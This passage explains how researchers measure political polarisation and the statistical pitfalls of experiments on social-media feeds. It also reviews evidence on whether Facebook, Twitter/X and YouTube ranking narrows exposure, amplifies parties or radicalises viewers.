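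Researchers usually measure affective polarisation as the gap between a person's thermometer ratings of their own party and of the other one. In the earlier example of four voters, this gap widened from 20 to 50 degrees. It can also widen because people warm to their own party, so it helps to see both ratings. Researchers also use trust questions, about how far people trust the other party to do what is right for the country, and social-distance questions, about how they would feel about having a friend, neighbour or son-in-law from that party.

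James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky compared these instruments in *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Polarization?* (2019). Thermometer and trust ratings were largely correlated, while social-distance answers captured something more distinct. Druckman and Levendusky also found that people rating "the other party" thought mainly of politicians, whom they disliked more than ordinary voters. A feed with fewer insults from opposing politicians could therefore raise thermometer ratings without changing how people feel about neighbours who vote the other way. In *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* (2022), Druckman, Klar and colleagues argue that vague questions exaggerate hostility towards ordinary members of the other party because people fall back on inaccurate stereotypes.

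Experimental effects can be compared with the long-term rise in the American thermometer gap. Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, reports that the gap grew by between 3.8 and 10.5 degrees from 1996 to 2016 in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The lower figure comes from face-to-face interviews alone, and the higher one also includes people who answered online in 2016. If people admit to colder feelings when no interviewer is present, part of the larger rise comes from adding online responses.

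Levy's own experiment offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets. Offering opposing outlets narrowed the gap by 0.58 degrees over two months, compared with offering like-minded ones. This change is small on a 100-degree scale, but it equals 6 to 15 per cent of the twenty-year rise, or one to three years of it at the average pace, so it may not be negligible.

### Putting a number on a population's polarisation

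An experiment that compares only average opinions can miss issue polarisation, because movements in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers therefore also need to describe how opinions are distributed, which they do in many ways. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses of polarisation, including the distance between the two most extreme people, the dispersion of everyone's views, and the share of the scale that nobody occupies. An appendix to *A Group-Based Approach to Measuring Polarization* sorts the measures in published studies into types, including distances, variance and bimodality.

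Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Bimodality means that a distribution has two peaks, and a common way to detect it is Sarle's bimodality coefficient, which in large samples is

bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

The bimodality coefficient combines skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis, which measures how much weight lies in its tails. The coefficient is 0.33 for a bell curve and cannot exceed 1. Researchers typically call a distribution bimodal when the coefficient is above 5/9, or about 0.56, as *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization* (2024) does.

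The economists Joan-Maria Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed a different index in 1994:

ER = Σ_i Σ_j π_i^(1+α) · π_j · |x_i − x_j|

Here π_i is the share of people at position x_i, and the sum runs over every pair of positions. The distance between positions represents alienation from other groups. The exponent α (0 < α ≤ 1.6) represents identification with one's own group, because a higher α gives relatively more weight to large groups whose members agree.

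The table applies all three to opinions about the wind farm, on the scale from −3 to +3.

| Electorate | Variance | Bimodality coefficient | Esteban–Ray (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Half at −2, half at +2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half at −3, half at +3 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Evenly spread over all seven points | 4 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 70% at +3, 20% at +2, 10% at +1 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

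*The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) rejects variance as a measure of polarisation because it can stay the same or even fall as camps form. On a seven-point scale from −3 to +3, variance is 4 both when opinions are spread evenly and when they are split equally between −2 and +2. If each of two equal camps is split evenly between moderates (±1) and radicals (±3), the variance is 5, and it drops to 4 when everyone in each camp gathers at ±2.

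The bimodality coefficient does not measure how far apart opinions are, so mild disagreement at ±1 scores as high as total opposition. It also gives 0.82 to the last electorate, although everybody in it supports the wind farm. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) warns that this error is likely wherever one side greatly outnumbers the other, as in disputes over vaccination.

The Esteban–Ray index avoids both problems, but its results depend on α. The mild camps at ±1 score higher than the even spread when α = 1, but lower when α is below about 0.66.

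Aranda, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure*, compared such indices with the judgement of 60 polarisation researchers, who had rated 15 invented distributions from 0 to 100 for an earlier study. The Esteban–Ray index put roughly 94 per cent of the pairs of distributions in the same order as the experts with α = 0.8, and about 76 per cent with α = 1.6. Aranda and colleagues propose an index that measures the least total effort needed to bring everyone to a common position. It did as well as the best version of Esteban–Ray, but they had chosen its settings by searching for a good fit to the same 15 distributions.

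They also give an example relevant to feeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, 40 people stand at 0.25 and 60 at 0.75, and then one of the 60 moves to 1. The variance rises, but polarisation falls under a version of their index that gives large groups extra weight, because the larger group has lost a member and one person at the extreme adds little. If a new ranking radicalised one user in a hundred, the choice of index could determine whether a study reported more polarisation or less.

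### Noise that looks like moderation or extremity

People who answer the same question twice, a month apart, often give different answers even though nothing has happened in between. Test–retest reliability is the correlation between the two sets of answers. If the reliability is 0.8, someone who scores 2 standard deviations (SD) above the mean the first time will on average score 1.6 SD above it the second time, even without any treatment.

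This happens because a very high score usually reflects a strong opinion plus some chance factor, such as a bad mood or a hasty reading of the question, that does not repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A researcher who recruited strong partisans, gave them opposing articles for a month and then measured them again could easily mistake this fall of 0.4 SD for moderation. The fall is about 13 times as large as the effect Levy found on an index of affective polarisation, which was about 0.03 SD.

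Moderates seem to become more extreme. With the same reliability and normally distributed answers, people who score exactly at the mean the first time will score an average of 0.48 SD above or below it the next time. A researcher who compares scores before and after without a control group could therefore conclude that opposing articles calm extremists and radicalise moderates when they have done neither. A randomly assigned control group solves the problem because its scores shift by the same amount on average.

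When extremity is scored as distance from the midpoint, random errors in people's answers also exaggerate it, but only for people near the middle. A voter who is neutral about the wind farm but answers carelessly might give −1, 0 or +1 equally often. The average answer is 0, which is right, but the average distance from the midpoint is 0.67, because errors in either direction count as extremity and cannot cancel. For a voter whose real position is +2 and who makes the same errors, the average distance is 2, which is right.

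A control group does not fix this if the treatment changes how noisy the answers are. Suppose confusing articles lead the neutral voter to answer anywhere from −2 to +2 with equal probability. The average distance from the midpoint rises from 0.67 to 1.2, which looks like polarisation although the voter is still neutral. Articles that made people answer more carefully would reduce the noise and appear to moderate their views.

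Distance from the midpoint also conflates issue polarisation with a general shift in one direction. If 60 of 100 voters are right of centre and all 100 move to the right by 0.1, the average distance from the midpoint rises by 0.02, even though the distances between voters have not changed.

Researchers ask several questions about the same thing mainly because averaging the answers reduces noise. If a single question has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four comparable questions has a reliability of 0.8.

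### How many people a study needs

Randomisation removes bias from noise, but the noise still makes a small effect hard to see. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. For 80 per cent power at the conventional 5 per cent significance level, each of two equal groups needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (1 − r²) / d²

people. The size of the effect in SD units is d, and r is the correlation between a baseline answer and the final one. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the desired power. Without a baseline survey, r is 0.

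| Effect | People per group, no baseline | People per group, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 390 | 140 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,600 | 570 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 6,300 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 56,500 |

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, d, so an effect a third as large requires nine times as many people. The baseline survey reduces the number needed because it accounts for most of the differences between people that are unrelated to the treatment. Demographic records are a poor substitute. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) cites a study in which commercial and administrative data explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in presidential vote choice, so using them would reduce the required sample by 0.5 per cent.

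Asking people the same question before and after a treatment might encourage them to repeat their first answer, which would hide real change. Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston found little sign of this in six experiments published in 2021, though most of their participants were experienced survey-takers.

A study that is too small can miss a real effect or exaggerate it. With 1,000 people per group and no baseline measure, the margin of error is about ±0.09 SD. If the true effect is 0.03 SD, such a study will miss it nine times out of ten. Researchers may then report that opposing views have no effect, even though their data are also consistent with an effect of 0.1 SD. A statistically significant estimate must be at least 0.088 SD in size, about three times the true effect, and roughly one in 25 of these estimates will have the wrong sign. If journals prefer significant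 findings, published small studies could include both exaggerated successes and spurious backfire effects.

### Offering opposing views and getting people to read them

Researchers can offer people opposing news but usually cannot make them read it, so there are two estimates of the effect. Suppose a charity randomly splits 10,000 Blue voters in half and offers one half a free subscription to a Red newspaper. Of the 5,000 people offered it, 2,000 accept. Six months later, the average rating of the Red party is 32 degrees in the half that received the offer and 30 in the other half.

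The intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of the offer on everyone who received it, is 2 degrees. If the offer did nothing for the 3,000 who declined, the whole difference must come from the 2,000 who accepted. The complier effect, the effect on people who took up the treatment because of the offer, is then

2 degrees / 0.40 = 5 degrees

Comparing the 2,000 directly with everyone else would be misleading, because Blue voters willing to read a Red newspaper probably felt warmer towards the Red party to begin with. Dividing by the take-up rate avoids this problem but assumes that the offer affects people only through the newspaper. If the offer irritates people who decline it, their colder ratings will distort the estimate for those who accept.

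Before repeating the offer, the charity would want to know the intention-to-treat effect. The complier effect is closer to the effect of reading the newspaper, but it applies only to people willing to read it. The 3,000 who refused might have reacted against the newspaper if they had read it, and we couldn't learn this from either number. About half the participants in Levy's experiment accepted the offer. The 0.58-degree narrowing is the intention-to-treat effect, and the corresponding effect on those who subscribed is 0.96 degrees.

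Studies need much larger samples when take-up is low. Broockman and colleagues give the example of a door-to-door campaign that changes the minds of 5 per cent of the people it reaches, but reaches only one in five. The difference between the treatment and control groups is then 1 percentage point, and they calculate that detecting it would take about 80,000 survey responses. If the canvassers reached everyone, 3,200 would be enough. The required sample is 25 times larger because the effect is five times smaller, and sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

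One remedy is a placebo, in which canvassers also visit the control group but talk about something unrelated. Researchers then compare only the people in each group who opened the door. Combined with a baseline survey, online questionnaires and several questions per topic, this cut the estimated cost of one typical study from over $1 million to about $20,000. In an experiment on feeds, a researcher could offer the treatment group a page of opposing news and the control group a page about gardening, then compare the people who accepted, though the two pages may attract different people.

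### Whether people mean what they answer

Participants may guess what a researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, a distortion psychologists call a demand effect. The risk seems obvious in an experiment that openly shows people opposing arguments and then asks whether they have become more tolerant.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether participants change their answers to match what they think researchers expect. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants, telling some nothing about the hypothesis, giving others a hint, and stating it outright to others. In one version, they told one group that they expected a particular result and another group that they expected the opposite. In another, they offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. Information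 about the hypothesis alone did not make the experiments' effects larger. Payment sometimes did, but not on average across the experiments.

This is fairly reassuring, but Mummolo and Peterson suggest that demand effects may be limited partly because participants are inattentive. Many could not identify the hypothesis even after reading it a few minutes earlier. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues this more strongly, drawing on Gaurav Sood's work on how much noise online surveys contain. If people barely read the instructions, they may barely read the opposing article either, and we could infer little from a finding of no effect about people who do read it. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a broader review, concludes that the potential impact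 is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. Still, people who spend weeks in a study of their own feed may get a stronger sense of what the researchers want than people who fill in a ten-minute questionnaire.

Partisans may also answer insincerely to support their side. In a 2015 study by John Bullock and colleagues, small payments for correct answers, similar in size to Mummolo and Peterson's bonus, halved the gap between partisans on factual questions. Some of the apparent disagreement was therefore probably insincere.

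The wording of a question can lead people to answer out of party loyalty, even when they all have the same facts. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed Americans small declines in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. The question mentioned either Democratic President Obama or a Republican Congress. When it mentioned the opposing party, people rated the same figures 5 to 10 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100.

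In research on feeds, a treatment could change how strongly people want to show support for their side without changing what they believe. Researchers can't check for this by paying participants for accurate answers, because a feeling thermometer rating has no correct answer. They can also record what people click, share or donate to, but people may do these things to show loyalty too.

### Dropout and multiple outcomes

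Randomisation makes groups comparable at the start, but people leave before the final survey, and the treatment may influence who leaves. Suppose that 80 per cent of Blue voters in a study rate the Red party at 35 degrees and 20 per cent rate it at 10, giving an average of 30. The researchers add Red posts to the treatment group's feeds. Nobody's feelings change, but half of those who gave the rating of 10 quit in disgust, which raises the average among those who remain to 32.2 degrees. The researchers would find an apparent warming of 2.2 degrees, nearly four times the effect in Levy's experiment.

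Dropout can bias results even when its rate is equal across groups, because different kinds of people may leave each group. A baseline survey lets researchers check whether those who remain in each group were similar at the start. In Levy's study, the control group was more likely to finish than the two groups that received offers. Dropout did not differ between those two groups, so comparing them with each other is more reliable than comparing either with the control group.

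Researchers also tend to measure many things at once. If a study tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5 per cent level and the treatment affects none of them, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will look significant. The thermometer, trust and social-distance questions could produce half a dozen outcomes for affective polarisation alone, and breaking the results down by party or age would add more. A researcher who picks out the interesting result after seeing the data can find support for almost any theory.

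Researchers usually guard against chance findings by registering the main outcomes in advance, combining related questions into one index, and requiring stronger evidence when they run many tests. The simplest correction for 20 tests is to divide the 5 per cent significance threshold by 20. Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD then takes about 33,000 people per group without a baseline measure, nearly twice as many as at the 5 per cent threshold. An index avoids most of this increase if its components respond to the treatment in the same way. If opposing views make people's opinions more moderate but their feelings towards the other side colder, an index that combines the two could show no effect.

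### Effects that fade or spread

The timing of the final survey can matter as much as the treatment. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. The treatments were designed to reduce partisan animosity, for example by correcting false beliefs about the other party or encouraging people to talk to its supporters. They reduced animosity by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. That is more than the lower estimate of the twenty-year rise in the thermometer gap, though the two figures do not measure exactly the same thing.

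Three-quarters of the improvement had disappeared after one week, leaving about 1.4 points, and almost none remained after two weeks, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025). Holliday and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. One gave 3,500 participants several treatments in one sitting, and the other gave more than 5,000 participants repeated treatments over time. Neither produced a substantially larger or longer-lasting effect.

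Unlike these treatments, a feed is something people return to every day, but its influence could build up only a little if the effects faded quickly. If each week's posts had the same effect and three-quarters of the accumulated effect faded before the next week, the total would level off at only a third more than the first week's effect. It would build up much more if the effects faded slowly, so a short experiment can't show what years of exposure do unless researchers also know how quickly the effects fade.

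Social media creates a further problem because users influence one another. Standard methods assume that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else's outcome, which statisticians call non-interference. Suppose a calmer feed makes each user 2 degrees warmer towards the other party and also makes their posts calmer, which affects their friends. If half of all users are in the treatment group, everyone has some calmer friends, and ratings in both groups rise by a further half a degree. The difference between the groups is still 2 degrees, because both ratings include that rise. If the platform gave everyone the calmer feed, the effect through friends would double to 1 degree and the total effect would be 3 degrees.

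Researchers can reduce interference by assigning whole clusters of connected users to the same feed, but this makes estimates less precise because people in a cluster resemble one another. With clusters of 100 people and a correlation of 0.01 between members' opinions, the sample required to detect an effect of 0.03 SD without a baseline measurement roughly doubles, to about 34,600 per group. The company may also change the control group's feed during the study, which is the main issue in a dispute about Facebook's experiments in 2020. Politicians and publishers write for the whole audience, so they have little reason to change their posts when the new ranking reaches only a small sample of users.

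## What observation of working platforms shows

Opinions are hard to measure, but companies can use their logs to count what their platforms show people, and outside researchers can collect this through browser extensions or automated accounts. Most evidence from working platforms is therefore about what people see and click on, and only a few studies measure how they feel about it. How varied a feed looks depends heavily on the baseline. The same feed can look narrow compared with all the news in the country and varied compared with what the user's friends post.

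### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), all Facebook employees, tracked news links on the platform for six months from July 2014. Their sample was 10.1 million active American users who stated a political ideology on their profile. They selected 226,000 stories about politics, world affairs and other serious news, and scored each by the average ideology of the people who shared it. Links to Fox News averaged +0.80 (conservative) and links to the Huffington Post −0.65 (liberal). Because the score depends on who shares a story, a neutral report of a Republican rally can count as conservative.

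The researchers then measured how much of the news was cross-cutting, meaning aligned with the other side, at each stage between a friend's post and a click. Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015), in *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, a companion post on the company's research site, gave these shares:

| Share of news from the other side | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If random users had shared it | 45% | 40% |
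| Shared by friends | 23% | 34% |
| Appeared in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked on | 20% | 29% |

Friends made the largest difference to the share of cross-cutting stories, especially for liberals. Ranking lowered that share by only about one percentage point, even though users saw fewer than a quarter of the links their friends had shared. In relative terms, liberals were 8 per cent less likely to see a story a friend had shared if it was cross-cutting rather than congenial, and conservatives were 5 per cent less likely. After adjustment for a story's position in the feed, liberals were 6 per cent less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on a congenial one, and conservatives were 17 per cent less likely.

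Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limit exposure to opposing content more than algorithms do. Their figures support this for conservatives, but for liberals ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking. The conclusion therefore holds for liberals only if the choice of friends counts as an individual choice, though Facebook also suggests friends. Only 9 per cent of American users stated an ideology on their profile, and those who did may have had more partisan habits than other users.

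The 2015 study covers only news that friends shared. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) uses aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election, including all the political news that could have appeared in their feeds. It measures segregation, the degree to which liberals and conservatives see different news. Segregation is zero if every story has the same mix of viewers, and complete if liberals and conservatives see none of the same stories.

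Ideological segregation on Facebook was high in the news people could have seen, higher in the news they saw, and highest in the news they engaged with. A substantial part of the news had an exclusively conservative audience, and there was no liberal equivalent. The researchers could not attribute the whole increase between available and seen news to the algorithm, because people also decide how often to log in and how far to scroll.

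Like-minded sources were common on Facebook in 2020 (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*), but few users were cut off from opposing views. In the 2015 data, among people whose friends had shared at least one story from each side, 96 per cent saw a story from the opposing side and 54 per cent clicked on one. The review *Social media echo chambers and political polarization* likewise reports that contact across political lines is more frequent than people commonly believe, and that social media users see more diverse news than they would through other media.

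### Which politicians Twitter amplified

Researchers at Twitter had a randomly assigned control group. When the company introduced ranking in 2016, it left 1 per cent of users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million accounts active each day, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They measured amplification as

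amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the posts / share of chronological-feed users who saw them) − 1

At 0 per cent, people with the ranked feed are as likely to see the posts as people with the other feed, and at 100 per cent they are twice as likely.

In a study of posts by national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one in six countries. In Canada, amplification was 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. In Germany, the difference was not significant.

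These figures are for whole parties. When the researchers looked at individual politicians, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two Red politicians reach the same 100 people in the chronological feed and each reaches 150 people in the ranked one, so each politician's amplification is 50 per cent. If both reach the same 150 people in the ranked feed, their party's amplification is also 50 per cent. If the two ranked audiences have no one in common, the party's audience grows from 100 to 300, an amplification of 200 per cent.

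Parties on the far left and far right, such as Vox in Spain and Die Linke and the AfD in Germany, generally gained less from Twitter's ranking than moderate parties in the same country. Results for American news outlets depended on which media-bias ratings the researchers used. Strongly partisan outlets on both sides gained more than those in the centre under AllSides' ratings, while outlets on the partisan left gained relatively little under Ad Fontes' ratings.

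The amplification measure counts viewers regardless of their politics, so it cannot show whether ranking narrows what people see. A Conservative MP's extra viewers in the ranked feed could be mostly Conservatives, which would fit a filter bubble, or mostly Labour voters, which would fit the opposite. Huszár and colleagues expect their figures to understate the effect of ranking, because people with the chronological feed still see what people with the ranked feed choose to share.

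Outside researchers found a similar tilt two years later. For *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026) set up 20 automated accounts before the 2022 American midterm elections. Each began by following one Senate candidate and then added up to 12 accounts a day. None ever liked, replied or posted, so Twitter built their feeds using the list of accounts they followed, with no engagement to draw on. In the 18 accounts with complete data, the politics of the followed accounts was the strongest predictor of the feed's slant. Ranking added a small shift to the right, whether the account's network leaned left, leaned right or was mixed. An experiment on X in 2023 also found a tilt towards conservative content.

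Duskin's team had also tested Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions. Accounts that followed the suggested users built less politically uniform networks than accounts that followed people whom their contacts had retweeted. Some of the simulations described earlier predict that link recommendations will sort people into camps, but in this test they sorted people less than the usual alternative, finding people through one's contacts.

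### Opponents at their most hostile

Milli and colleagues examined which political side's posts users saw and how they felt about them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed. Each user then answered questions about both sets of posts, shown in random order.

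In the chronological feed, 11 per cent of political posts came from the other side, compared with 16 per cent in the ranked feed. The share from the user's own side barely changed, at 48 and 50 per cent respectively. Ranking therefore gave people a larger share of posts from the other side, whereas a filter bubble would give them a smaller one.

The ranked posts were also angrier. Users judged that 46 per cent of the political posts in the ranked feed expressed hostility towards the author's opponents, compared with 38 per cent in the chronological feed. After reading ranked posts, users felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side and 0.08 SD better about their own. They valued the ranked political posts 0.18 SD less than the chronological ones, although Twitter's internal tests had shown that ranking makes people spend more time on the platform.

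Ranking posts by predicted replies could select the most hostile opponents. Suppose a Blue user's feed has room for 20 of 1,000 posts by Red accounts, and 50 of the 1,000 are insulting. A chronological feed would show about one insult. If insults are ten times as likely as other posts to draw a reply, a feed that picks posts with probability proportional to their predicted replies would show about seven. A feed that takes the 20 posts with the highest predictions would show 20 insults, provided the predictions are accurate.

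Someone with such a feed could read posts from the other side every day and rarely see a good argument from it. Adding more opposing posts would not help much if the same ranking selected them. People's experience of such feeds is also weak evidence of how they would respond to opposing views in general, because the opposing posts they see are unusually provocative.

Ranking posts by what users say they want to see reduces the hostility in their feeds, but also their exposure to the other side. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 posts collected for each person and re-ranked them by whether the person wanted to see posts like them. The new feed was less angry and hostile, mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. This feed and the engagement-based one did not differ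 significantly in how they made people feel about either side. Half of the 20 posts had been chosen for their high engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents to rank.

Participants in this study reported their feelings about single posts immediately after reading them, and those feelings may not last. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

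Epstein and colleagues studied values on X and found a related mismatch between what users care about and what ranking promotes. They used a language model to label the values, such as tradition and caring for others, expressed in posts from the accounts that each of their 715 users followed. They then calculated the rank correlation between how each user ranked the values and how prominent the values were in the posts. A correlation of +1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

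The correlation for all posts from followed accounts was 0.30, so people had chosen accounts that broadly fitted their values. Among these posts, the ones the algorithm favoured had a correlation of −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a repeat of the study, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. Users sensed the difference between the parties but thought the algorithm fitted their values better than it did.

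This result supports the idea of a reversed filter bubble only indirectly, because values are not party positions. X's ranking favoured posts about tradition, following rules and national security over posts about caring for others, but a Democrat could see more posts about tradition or security that other Democrats had written. Posts that attracted a lot of engagement across the platform also fitted Republicans' values better, so an algorithm that favoured generally popular posts could produce the same mismatch without any angry replies. Epstein told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content overall, or that Democrats might engage more often with posts they disagree with.

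### Did YouTube radicalise its viewers?

People worried that YouTube leads viewers to increasingly extreme videos, a pattern known as a rabbit hole. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci popularised this idea in 2018, writing that the site's recommendations seemed to "constantly up the stakes". In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain that a rabbit hole requires more than a filter bubble, since the recommendations must both match the user's leaning and become more extreme over time.

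Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues provided the best-known evidence for this concern in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020). They collected more than 330,000 videos from 349 channels, with comments by nearly six million users. Some channels belonged to the alt-right, a white nationalist movement. Others belonged to two less extreme groups: the "alt-lite", which shares some of the movement's themes but disavows white supremacy, and the "intellectual dark web", a loose set of commentators on contentious subjects.

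People who commented on channels in the less extreme groups were more likely to comment on alt-right channels later. YouTube also recommended alt-right channels alongside videos from those groups, though the researchers found no direct recommendations from mainstream news to the alt-right. Liu and colleagues point out that these data cannot separate the algorithm's influence from users' preferences. Someone already moving to the right would show the same pattern of comments with or without recommendations.

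Web browsing records help show how people reach radical videos on YouTube. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues followed a large representative panel of Americans from 2016 to 2019. Many views came from links on other websites, and people's consumption of radical videos was related to what they read elsewhere on the web.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Annie Chen and colleagues combined browser records with a survey. Few people watched alternative or extremist channels. Those who did were more likely to hold hostile sexist attitudes and tended to subscribe to the channels already. Liu and colleagues note that a recommendation could still have introduced these viewers to a channel before they subscribed.

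Researchers have also used automated accounts to record what YouTube recommends. For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Muhammad Haroon and colleagues gave each of 100,000 accounts a political leaning by having it watch videos with that leaning. YouTube recommended videos that matched the leaning of partisan accounts, and right-leaning accounts received more of them as they followed the recommendations further. Channels that the researchers considered problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, never made up more than 2.5 per cent of recommendations, but over a third of the accounts received at least one recommendation from such a channel.

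A small share of recommendations can therefore reach many people, and writers can make the same problem look trivial by citing the share or alarming by citing the number of people reached. Neither figure measures how many people changed their minds. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites a finding that only 0.4 per cent of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, as evidence that journalists overstate the algorithm's role. According to the Computational Social Science Lab's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online*, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but made up about 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their feeds.

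### Separating the algorithm from the user

An automated account that always clicks on the top recommendation shows where the recommendations lead, but few people use YouTube that way. Megan Brown and colleagues came closer to real use by asking people to log in to their own accounts and click through more than 20 recommendations following a fixed rule. The recommendations matched the participants' ideology only modestly and leaned slightly to the right for everyone. Because participants did not choose which recommendations to click, the study cannot show how much users' choices matter.

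In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared what people watched with an estimate of what they would have watched by relying on recommendations alone. They made the estimate using counterfactual bots, which are automated accounts that each start with a real person's viewing history and then follow YouTube's recommendations.

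The researchers first have several bots watch the same videos that a real user watched, so that YouTube has the same viewing history for each. One bot then continues with the videos the user actually watched next. The others follow a rule, such as always playing the first recommendation beside the current video. The researchers calculate

difference = partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos − partisanship of the user's videos

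For example, a Red user's next 50 videos might include 30 highly partisan ones, while a bot that uses a rule to choose only from recommendations watches 20. The method attributes the ten extra videos to the user, who may have found them through searches, subscriptions or links, or picked them from among the recommendations. If the bot had watched 40 highly partisan videos, the recommendations would have been more partisan than the user's own choices.

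The bots that relied on recommendations watched, on average, less partisan content than the real users had, and the gap was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. In a second test, bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos. The recommendations beside the videos lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while those on the homepage changed more slowly.

These results count against the idea that YouTube pulls unwilling viewers towards the extremes, but they do not show what people would watch if YouTube recommended nothing. Suppose every list of ten recommendations contains two partisan videos, and a user always picks one of them. A bot that picks at random would watch 20 per cent partisan videos and the user 100 per cent, and the method would attribute the difference to the user. Yet the user might never have found those videos without the list. Earlier recommendations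 may also have shaped the viewing history that each bot copies. And because a bot has no opinions to change, the method cannot detect changes in a user's tastes caused by what they watch.

YouTube changed its recommendation algorithm in 2019, so later audits cannot show whether the earlier version radicalised people. Hosseinmardi's browsing data cover 2016 to 2019, and they also suggest that user demand mattered most. However, the data do not include the recommendations people saw, only the pages they visited.

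### Trends across age groups and countries

Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that polarisation had grown more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although older people were much less likely to use the internet or social media (*Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, 2017). If social media were the main cause of rising polarisation, we might expect it to have risen fastest among the people who use social media most. The researchers measured polarisation with an index that combined eight measures, including dislike of the other party, partisan sorting and straight-ticket voting. All but one of the eight showed the same pattern, so the result does not depend on how the researchers combined them.

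The same economists compared twelve wealthy democracies over four decades in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*. Affective polarisation rose most in the United States. It rose less in five other countries and fell in the remaining six, including Germany and Sweden. Internet use rose in all twelve, so it cannot by itself explain why affective polarisation rose in some countries and fell in others.

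A rough calculation shows how much such comparisons can exclude. Suppose an index of polarisation rises by 10 points among young people, 80 per cent of whom take up social media, and by 20 points among old people, 20 per cent of whom do. In each group,

rise in polarisation = (share who take up social media × effect on each user) + effect of other causes

If social media adds 10 points for each user, it accounts for 8 of the 10 points among the young and 2 of the 20 among the old. Other causes must then have added 2 points among the young and 18 among the old. This is possible, since older Americans watch more cable news, for instance. But anyone who thinks social media has such a large effect needs to explain why other causes affected the old so much more.

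Smaller effects are much harder to exclude. A change as small as the 0.58 degrees in Levy's experiment could easily go undetected among the other differences between age groups or countries. The same platform might also polarise people in a country with two hostile parties but not in one where several parties govern in coalition.

These studies also compare people by their use of the internet or social media, rather than comparing ranked feeds with chronological ones. Twitter introduced its ranked feed only in 2016, after much of the rise in American polarisation had happened. The calculation also assumes that social media affects only its users. If journalists and politicians pick up arguments on Twitter and repeat them on television, pensioners who have never used the app will hear them too. Comparing users with non-users would then underestimate the platform's influence.

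### How ranking changes what people post

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that debates about feeds focus on whether ranking changes individual readers' beliefs and neglect its effect on what people write. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience, people who post learn which messages spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. Clementson writes about misinformation, but the argument also applies to hostile political posts. The supply could change even if no author adapted, because people whose posts ranked badly might lose interest and leave.

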